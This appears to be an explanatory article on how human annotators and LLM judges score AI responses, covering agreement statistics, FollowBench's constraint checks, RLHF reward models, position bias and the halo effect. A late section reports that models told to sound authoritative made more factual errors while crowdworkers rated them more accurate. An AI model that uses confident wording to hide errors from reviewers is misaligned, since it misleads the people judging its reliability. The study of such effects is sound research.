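# The limits of human and model judges in scoring the quality of AI responses

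## How helpfulness, accuracy and depth are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays, give advice and explain things, and most of that work has no answer key. Researchers therefore usually rely on a judge to score the responses. Sometimes the judge is an annotator, a person recruited to do the scoring. Increasingly it is a model judge, another language model prompted to do the scoring, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Both kinds of judge have biases and contradict themselves, so researchers have proposed a narrower test to use alongside them, which checks whether a response meets the explicit requirements, or constraints, in the request.

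Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, a test of how well models follow detailed instructions, include a request that separates the two approaches. A user asks why the moon is visible during the day, wants the answer as a table of reasons and explanations, and allows at most 20 words per explanation. Suppose two models respond, each with a tidy table. One of them explains the moon's brightness like this:

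> The Moon reflects sunlight. It is comparatively close to Earth, so its disc is bright enough to see against the scattered blue light of the daytime sky, much as a lamp stays visible in a lit room.

That is 41 words. The other model manages with 12:

> The Moon reflects enough sunlight to be visible against the blue sky.

Someone who rates overall quality will probably prefer the long version, because it explains more and reads better. A programmatic check, a short program that decides whether a response meets a constraint, counts the words in the cell and compares the count with 20. The long version fails this check and the short one passes. A 12-word explanation claiming that the moon glows because it is hot would also pass, because the program checks only the number of words.

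### What the three words mean

Helpfulness is the broadest of the three. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, want a helpful AI to make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and to ask for any details it needs. It should also redirect badly conceived requests, such as a request to build a website in assembly language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, told annotators that a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task, and that rambling makes it less helpful. By either definition, the 41-word explanation should lose marks for helpfulness too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers did not define the word and mostly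 let crowdworkers interpret it as they saw fit.

A response is accurate if what it says about the world is true. Annotators for Ouyang and colleagues also had to check whether it was misleading. If a question rests on a false premise, the response should refute the premise rather than hedge. Askell and colleagues add calibration, which means that claims a model makes with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

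Depth is how much a response explains beyond the bare answer, including mechanisms, exceptions and consequences. Scoring prompts tend to name depth without defining it.

Of the three qualities, only accuracy has a correct score that is the same for everyone, though people can still disagree about whether a response is misleading. Askell and colleagues call honesty more objective than helpfulness, but concede that all their criteria are somewhat subjective. Helpfulness depends on whether the response solved the problem of the person who asked, and the judge is usually someone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had not written the prompts and might have misread what the writers wanted.

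Depth is even harder to define. A judge can count topics or steps, but how many of them make an answer deep depends on the reader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two responses about business etiquette in Japan, each listing seven points. GPT-4 preferred the response shown first, calling it more detailed and wider in range. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same reasons for preferring the other response and said the one it had previously chosen lacked depth.

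### Who judges, and in what format

Annotators range from anonymous crowdworkers to experts. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Zheng and colleagues used 58 people, mostly graduate students, for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer.

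Human and model judges usually score responses in one of two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-response scoring, the judge gives one response a number, often from 1 to 10, without seeing another.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, because *n* models make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs: 15 for six models, 1,225 for fifty. Single-response scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, add that context easily sways a single score when the judge has no reference answer (a trusted answer to compare with). *AlpacaEval*, a popular automatic benchmark, compromises by comparing every model with one fixed reference model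 and reporting the share of comparisons each model wins, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) instead uses absolute ratings on several separate qualities.

Model judges spread quickly after 2023, in large part because they cost much less than human judges. AlpacaEval's developers paid crowdworkers $300 for 1,000 judgments and estimated the working time at a little over ten hours. Their GPT-4 judge did the same number for $13.60 in 24 minutes. Older automatic methods couldn't replace human judges because they mostly count the words a response shares with a reference answer, and an open-ended question has many good answers that share few words. Model judges also appealed because they often agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues put GPT-4's agreement with people at over 80%, about the rate at which their human experts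 agreed with one another. In June 2023, LMSYS added GPT-4's grades to its public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, next to a rating based on 42,000 votes from visitors (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

Model judges have since been used for more than ranking chatbots. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses four of them to grade magistrate-level legal work, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes them as a practical tool for both training and evaluating models. AlpacaEval's documentation, however, advises against relying on its judge for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

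### Six qualities, one verdict

In the pairwise version of their MT-Bench prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. They list six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell the judge to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. The judge then writes a short explanation and outputs one letter, for the first assistant, the second or a tie. In the single-response version, the judge considers the same six factors and gives a rating from 1 to 10, but the prompt leaves out the phrase about following instructions.

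Neither version specifies how much weight each factor gets. An accurate but shallow response may receive a 7, and so may a deep one with a mistake. Zheng and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that the qualities "are all combined into a single metric". The written explanation helps a little, though GPT-4 explained both of its verdicts on Japanese etiquette with equal confidence.

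Ouyang and colleagues gave their human annotators an explicit rule for such trade-offs. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. The more helpful output could still rank higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical or legal advice. But when they collected training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness first. Either ordering is defensible, and the same pair of responses might be ranked differently under each.

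Some commercial tools now separate the qualities. *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, an AWS documentation page for Bedrock, contains a prompt instructing the judge to rate only logical cohesion, on a five-step scale, and to penalise flawed reasoning even when the final answer is correct. A template in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* lists instruction following, groundedness, helpfulness and verbosity, then instructs the judge to give a score based on rubrics.

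### What makes a judge "aligned"

Jiang and colleagues describe the usual model judge as "strongly aligned". The phrase refers to how the model was built, and it does not mean that the model judges correctly. Ouyang and colleagues set out the recipe. They first had annotators write good responses to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to imitate them. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number *r*. They fitted it so that the gap between two responses' numbers predicts which one an annotator would choose:

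P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. Finally, the language model generated responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusted it to produce responses with a high *r*, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour after the imitation stage.

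This works well when judged by annotators' preferences. They preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than "human values" in any broader sense. The reward model also matched those preferences only roughly. It picked the response that annotators preferred about 72% of the time within the group that trained it, and about 70% for annotators it had not learned from.

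Zheng and colleagues argue that model judges can be trusted partly because this training already gives them "strong human alignment." But a judge trained to please annotators may also pick up their weaknesses. Stanford CRFM's *alpaca farm* (2023) reports that preference training raised a model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 44% to 55%, as scored by people. The trained model also wrote much longer answers, and the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from style and how much from correctness.

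### Measuring whether two judges agree

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose an annotator and a model judge each sort the same 100 responses into good and poor:

| | Model judge: good | Model judge: poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: good** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Annotator: poor** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The annotator and the model judge agree on 90 of the 100 responses (85 good and 5 poor), so raw agreement is 90%. Yet the model judge rated poor only five of the ten responses that the annotator rated poor. Raw agreement is high because nearly all the responses are good. Two judges who each rated responses "good" at random 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

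Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge had put half the responses in each category, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 model judges on three benchmarks and finds that raw agreement exceeds kappa by an average of 38.6 points on one, 24.0 on another and 10.4 on the third. Part of this gap comes from how kappa is calculated. When two verdicts are used equally often, 80% raw agreement always gives a kappa of 0.60, twenty points lower. But the gap varies so much between benchmarks that a raw figure from one is a poor guide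 to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical uses, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and points to the effect of one dominant rating category.

Agreement rates also depend on how researchers treat ties. A judge who picks at random will match another judge about a third of the time if a tie is a possible verdict, and half the time if ties are excluded. Zheng and colleagues' figure of over 80% excludes ties.

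Correlation, unlike raw agreement, measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. If an annotator gives five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a harsher model judge gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 but raw agreement is zero. Comparing the two measures can help show whether judges disagree mainly because some are harsher than others. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three model judges score the same 200 samples on each quality and found poor agreement on some qualities. The correlation between the judges' rankings was about as low as their agreement on scores, so differing harshness could not be the main explanation.

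Researchers also compute correlation on whole leaderboards, where a judge can look far more accurate than it does on individual verdicts. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human annotators on 69.2% of response pairs, while its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Averaging over hundreds of requests cancels out random mistakes but not systematic ones. The four judges in Magis-Bench ranked models almost identically (0.984 on a scale where 1 is complete consensus), which its researchers take as a sign that the judges respond to quality. That may well be right, but four judges that all preferred long answers would also agree with one another.

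### FollowBench's objection

The measures in the last few paragraphs all compare one judge with another. Jiang and colleagues instead object to what the judges assess. They call scoring by human annotators or strongly aligned models the "dominant paradigm" for testing whether a model can follow instructions, and they list the same six qualities as the MT-Bench prompt. They argue that such scoring ignores the constraints inside an instruction, which they call "essential and objective standards".

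They back this up with a small experiment. Three experts decided whether the responses in 100 cases met all their constraints, and the researchers took the majority view as correct. GPT-4 with a standard quality prompt matched that view 67% of the time. When the prompt made GPT-4 check the constraints one by one, the match rose to 88%, slightly above the experts' 85% agreement with one another. The comparison is a bit unfair because the quality prompt didn't mention constraints. The researchers counted any score above 5 out of 10 as "all constraints met", and another cut-off would have given a different figure. Still, people use quality scores to conclude that a model follows instructions, and here the scores gave the wrong answer in a third of cases.

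Only some constraints are objective. A program can check a 20-word limit by counting, but FollowBench also treats a request to answer in the style of Shakespeare with a touch of humour as a constraint, and no program can check that way whether a response meets it.

Some researchers did consider constraints before 2023. About 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues contained explicit constraints, and their evaluation form had a yes-or-no box for whether a response satisfied them, separate from the overall quality score of 1 to 7. But the reward model learned from rankings, where breaking a word limit could lower a response's rank a lot or not at all, depending on how much the annotator cared.

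## How often human annotators and model judges agree

A model judge's rate of agreement with people is usually compared with how often people agree with one another. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is doing poorly if two annotators pick the same winner in 95% of comparisons, but about as well as can be expected if they do so in 65%. Human agreement varies a great deal from one study to the next.

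### People against people

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional scriptwriters to write everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a novice through a recipe or an adviser helping a student choose a major. At each turn, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote its own next line. Five annotators compared that line with the scriptwriter's, without knowing where either came from. They rated how closely the lines matched in content on a five-point scale and in style on a three-level scale, and judged whether the model's line was a reasonable thing to say next.

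The lines were short, averaging 245 characters, but all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items. Full agreement among five people is hard to reach. If each independently gave an item's most popular rating 75% of the time, all five would give it on about 24% of items (0.75⁵). But the average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also low, at 0.33.

Subasic and colleagues included two kinds of control line, one that GPT-4o had reworded from the scriptwriter's original and one picked at random. Annotators agreed most on these. In pilot studies, the researchers had also tried pairwise comparison, asking which of two lines was more reasonable, but annotators struggled to choose when both were reasonable. The researchers settled on a yes-or-no question because people could tell whether a line made sense.

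Agreement can also be very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Presumably many were plainly bad, and correlation rises when the items differ widely in quality. With stronger models, annotators see fewer easy cases because more of the comparisons are between two good responses.

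Experts don't necessarily agree with one another more than amateurs do. SummEval, a dataset from 2021, contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, recounts that the experts scored the summaries in two rounds. In the first, they agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers did, at 0.41 against 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two raters and ordered scales. The experts then saw one another's scores and rated again, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise probably came from experts correcting slips and some from experts moving towards their colleagues, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

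### The 80% figure and the trouble with ties

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judges over 80% of the time, excluding ties. They used about 3,000 expert votes on MT-Bench and another 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. People agreed with one another at about the same rate, so the researchers concluded that a model judge was a promising alternative to human evaluation.

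A model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even without detecting anything that they miss. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people drawn at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 80% of the time, because it never picks the less popular response.

Excluding ties also removes many of the hardest comparisons, because an annotator who calls a tie has usually found the two responses too close to separate. A tie from a model means something slightly different. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted.

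*Reliability without Validity* repeats the comparison on a much larger scale and with newer models. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 21 general-purpose models from nine providers as judges, ranging from Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert verdicts, RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and JudgeBench supplied 350 items labelled for objective correctness. Every judge received the same pairwise prompt and ran at the setting that makes its output least random. The researchers also switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may understate what some of these judges can do.

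On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the experts ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, about the same as in 2023, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's real ability by 34 to 41 percentage points, and that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

The formula for kappa doesn't support that conversion. The researchers assume MT-Bench's three possible verdicts are about equally common, which puts chance agreement at one third. Claude Opus 4.6 had raw agreement of 0.848, so its kappa should be (0.848 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77, but the reported figure is 0.489. For that figure to be right, chance agreement would have to be about 70%, which would require a single verdict to make up more than 80% of the labels.

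The likeliest explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The researchers define raw agreement so that it leaves out every item that the human expert called a tie. They compute kappa against "the human label set", and they describe that set for MT-Bench as having three labels, ties included. They never state outright that kappa includes the ties, but an invented set of 100 comparisons shows how well this would account for the gap:

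| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: A** | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| **Person: B** | 4 | 34 | 2 | 40 |
| **Person: tie** | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| **Total** | 47 | 47 | 6 | 100 |

The person named a winner in 80 comparisons, and the judge named the same one in 68 (85%). Over all 100 comparisons, the two gave the same verdict only 70 times, because the judge picked a winner in 18 of the 20 comparisons that the person called ties. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.388, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388) = 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, had nearly the same agreement rate and kappa, 0.849 and 0.511. The share of ties in MT-Bench may differ from the 20% in the table.

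RewardBench's labels contain no ties, so its reported kappas can be checked against raw agreement. With two equally common labels, kappa should be twice the raw agreement, minus 1. Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 0.943 gives a kappa of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879. For all 21 judges, the formula comes within about 0.04 of the reported kappa. The two measures are therefore consistent on RewardBench, but not on MT-Bench.

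Balanced labels lower the level of chance agreement, from 82% to 50% in the earlier example of good and poor responses. The researchers believe that balance raises it, and they attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to the benchmark's balanced labels. With three balanced labels, correcting for chance should reduce a judge's agreement by only half its rate of disagreement, or about 8 points for a judge with 85% agreement.

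Claude Opus 4.6 picked the same winner as the expert about 85% of the time when the expert saw a winner. When ties count, its kappa of 0.489 corresponds to raw agreement of about 66%, assuming chance agreement of one third. The 66% figure is more relevant to anyone comparing two strong models, because their responses will often be close in quality.

### Which people the judge agrees with

All of these figures are for "people" as a single group. Narayanan used SummEval to test whether grouping people this way is safe, because it is one of the few datasets that publish separate ratings from two groups for the same items. SummEval contains summaries of the same 100 news articles by 16 summarisation systems. Both groups rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

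Narayanan had a single judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, rate all 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities. Rather than have the judge write out a score, Narayanan averaged the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which removes the randomness of generated text. Across the four qualities, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

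The crowdworkers' ratings don't look like random clicking. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. On relevance, this was slightly higher than the corresponding figure for the experts.

A weak judge can't explain the model's low correlation with the crowdworkers either, because the three experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Narayanan also ran five smaller versions of the same model. From the smallest to the largest, a 64-fold increase in size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

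The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have been responding to different things. Narayanan calculated that the system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, perhaps because they were partly rating how clear or interesting the news story was. Their ratings therefore could not help anyone find the best summarisation system, which is what such ratings are usually for.

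Researchers often check that annotators agree with one another before using their ratings as a standard, but this check would not have revealed the problem, because both groups pass it comfortably. The estimated reliability of the average coherence rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet a team would have concluded that the judge was useless if it had only the crowdworkers' ratings, and fairly good if it had only the experts'.

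The study used one dataset and model judges from one family, none larger than 32 billion parameters. The procedures also differed, since only the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the split or claim that the experts were right. Experts and the public don't always diverge this much. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with both the MT-Bench experts and the Chatbot Arena visitors over 80% of the time. But Narayanan's study shows that an agreement figure means little without a description of the human judges.

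### Better results with experts

Some recent comparisons are much more favorable to model judges. In their paper on *InsightPro*, a system that helps AI agents come up with research ideas, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 72 ideas on six measures, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts did not know which system had produced each idea. The average correlation between the experts' scores was 0.57. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, and it agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other on every measure except soundness, where the experts agreed least. The weakest of the five model judges, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43.

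On a difficult, subjective task, a current model can agree with experts about as well as they agree with one another. With only 72 ideas, the difference between 0.57 and 0.59 could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas itself, so the test doesn't show how well it judges other models' work.

Model judges can appear to exceed the human level of agreement when their scores are compared with the average of several people's scores, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) gives an example in which three people and five model judges rated the same answers. On one criterion, the people's scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with one another, and the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with a single person's. When the researchers compared the same judges' scores with the average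 of all three people's, the correlation rose to 0.52.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. If a judge has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* people, and those people have a correlation of *h* with one another, then its correlation with their average is

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*h*))

With *r* = 0.418, *k* = 3 and *h* = 0.474, this gives the 0.52 that Mukherjee and colleagues found. For the research ideas, where *h* was 0.57, a judge exactly as good as one of the experts would have a correlation of about 0.67 with the average of all three. If GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is a correlation with that average, the model is somewhat worse than an expert. If it is the average of the model's separate correlations with the three experts, the model matches an expert.

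Medicine has the largest collection of comparisons between model judges and experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies. Raw agreement ranges from 0.66 to 0.96 in the 13 studies that report it, with a median of 0.83. The median kappa across 10 studies is 0.78, well above any kappa on MT-Bench, and the median correlation across 13 studies is 0.69.

The type of task explains much of the spread. A panel of four models reached 0.96 when it scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. In another study, a judge that checked individual statements in hospital records agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. Raw agreement was only 0.73 for mental health counselling, where the scoring criteria use more subjective language. GPT-4o's safety scores for counselling responses correlated with the experts' scores at just 0.48. Medical judges tend to do well when they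 have a detailed rubric or a source document to check against, which a general request to rate an answer's quality doesn't provide.

The medians probably slightly overstate model judges' agreement with humans, because a team whose judge did badly has less reason to publish the result. Researchers also have some freedom in choosing what to count as agreement. In one of the studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard can be very lenient, because when experts are split on a yes-or-no question, any answer agrees with at least one of them.

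High agreement on one set of items may not carry over to a slightly different set. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when it checked altered versions of them.

### Agreement among model judges

Human ratings are expensive, so some teams compare several model judges with one another and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this practice on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated each answer, as did five models: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The average correlations between individual raters were as follows:

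| Criterion | Person with person | Judge with judge | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with one another about as much as the people did. But agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% of the level among people. If the models had been picking up the same qualities as the people, with some random error, all three levels of agreement would be similar. The models instead seem to share standards that differ from the people's, which the researchers suggest is due to overlapping training data and similar training methods.

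Task quality is the exception. It is the only criterion that concerns requirements a judge can verify, and the models reached 88% of the human level on it. The same five models rated the same answers on every criterion, so the difference comes from the criterion. This fits the medical results and supports the argument in FollowBench that explicit constraints give a judge a firmer basis for scoring than overall quality does.

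A second dataset, of medical advice in three Indian languages, shows a wider gap. When model judges picked the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.45 with one another and 0.13 with people. Adding more judges didn't help much, because the panel's average moved towards the models' shared view rather than the human one. Both datasets are in languages that may be harder for these models than English, and none of the five judges in the table is a current flagship. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the near-identical rankings from the four judges in *Magis-Bench*.

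Judges that agree on which systems are best can still give the same system very different scores. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave several idea-generating systems only older papers, then had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the systems' proposals anticipated the direction of a later paper. Both judges ranked the same two systems highest. But GPT-6 Astra judged that one of the other systems had anticipated the direction of 67% of the later papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 40%.

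A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that its scores are accurate. Tiwari ran two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three times on each of the 300 GPT-2 responses. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of responses, respectively. But their correlations with the nine people, who were almost unanimous, were 0.28 and 0.34, and LLaMA-3-8B scored the responses 23 points too high on average. Larger experiments had similar results. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in *Reliability without Validity*, but it ranked 18th of 21 for agreement with the MT-Bench experts and consistently preferred responses in a particular position.

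### Disagreement without error

Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes, since people get tired and misread things. Others come from different preferences, as when two annotators disagree about FollowBench's table on the daytime moon because one values a full explanation and the other a short one. Neither has made an error, and further training would only teach one of them to apply the other's taste.

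Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, looked for differences among nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. They rated qualities such as innovativeness, market size and competitive advantage, which depend partly on outside knowledge and on what the expert thinks matters in a business. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they assigned scores.

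The researchers then tried to make a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, score proposals as each expert had. Without any adjustment, the model's score exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. A rate of "agreement with experts" based on only one of these two people would therefore depend heavily on which one was chosen.

The researchers also used model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model, to build in information about each expert. They expected an expert's own scoring criteria to help, but for seven of the nine experts, adding the criteria made the model less accurate than using information about the expert's background alone. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgment is partly tacit, relying on experience that experts can't fully put into words. They also acknowledge that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so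 the criteria may be rationalisations. A third possible explanation is that a model with 8 billion parameters is too weak to make good use of written criteria.

If many disagreements reflect real differences of opinion, a model judge should match people less often on the items that divide them. Subasic and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped items by how many of the five annotators had chosen the most common rating. On a five-point scale, a model judge gave that rating 34% of the time when only two annotators had chosen it, 38% when three or four had, and 63% when all five had. For yes-or-no verdicts, the figures were about 76%, 80% and 93%.

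Some of a model judge's apparent errors therefore occur because there is no settled answer to match. But this can't explain all of them, since on the five-point scale the judge still missed more than a third of the ratings on which all five people agreed.

### Agreement without correctness

Agreement is also weak evidence of who is right. Suppose one response in each pair is better, annotators choose it 80% of the time, and a model judge agrees with them 85% of the time. The judge could be right anywhere from 65% of the time, if it disagrees with the annotators only when they are right, to 95%, if it disagrees only when they are wrong. A judge that was always right would agree with these annotators only 80% of the time, and would have a lower agreement rate than one that was otherwise right but had learned to copy most of their mistakes.

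Model judges can get better at identifying correct answers without agreeing more with human experts. *Reliability without Validity* tested three OpenAI models released over nearly two years, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Their kappas with the human experts on MT-Bench were almost the same, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same models scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61.

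## Experiments on what sways human annotators

Annotators who agree with one another may all be making the same mistake. To look for such mistakes, researchers change one feature of a response, such as its tone, and check whether annotators' scores for another, such as accuracy, also change. If annotators report fewer factual errors when the wording is more confident, tone is affecting their accuracy scores.

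### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, began by asking what a single quality score measures. They listed ten errors that would count against a response to almost any request:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's limits, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
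- refusing a reasonable request
- breaking a formatting or length requirement
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers marked which of these errors each response contained. A separate group, which never saw the list, scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people.

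The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the second group's scores from the first group's error marks:

predicted score = *b* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*e*₁₀

Each *e* is 1 if the response has that error and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the number of points the error takes off the score. The weights were fitted with Lasso, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The other four errors were very rare in these responses, so the result doesn't mean that people would overlook, say, harmful content.

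Factual errors may have received a small weight because the people scoring quality did not care about them or did not notice them. The people marking errors may also have missed many, in which case the regression treated inaccurate responses as accurate and underestimated how much errors lower the scores. Either way, the overall scores reflect whether a model attempted the task more than whether it got its facts right.

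### The halo effect

To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers showed some responses under the wrong request. A correct recipe for sloe gin, for example, might appear under a request to summarise a news article. Annotators scored the mismatched response below the one beside it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

A recipe paired with the wrong request is irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked mismatched responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed, which is correct. Those errors are easy to see, but checking a fact takes work, and an annotator who already dislikes a response may assume that its facts are wrong too.

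Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators' first impression of a response influences their answers about particular errors. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is a problem for any form that scores helpfulness, accuracy and depth separately, because all three scores may partly reflect the same general impression.

Asking annotators about particular errors can also influence their overall impression. In almost every case, the overall scores from annotators who marked errors on a list were more closely related to those errors than the scores from annotators who hadn't seen the list. Putting a checklist on the same form as an overall quality score may therefore change what people mean by quality.

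### Confident wording

In their second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left out refusals because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

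| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% of responses |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious responses probably did better in the researchers' check because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

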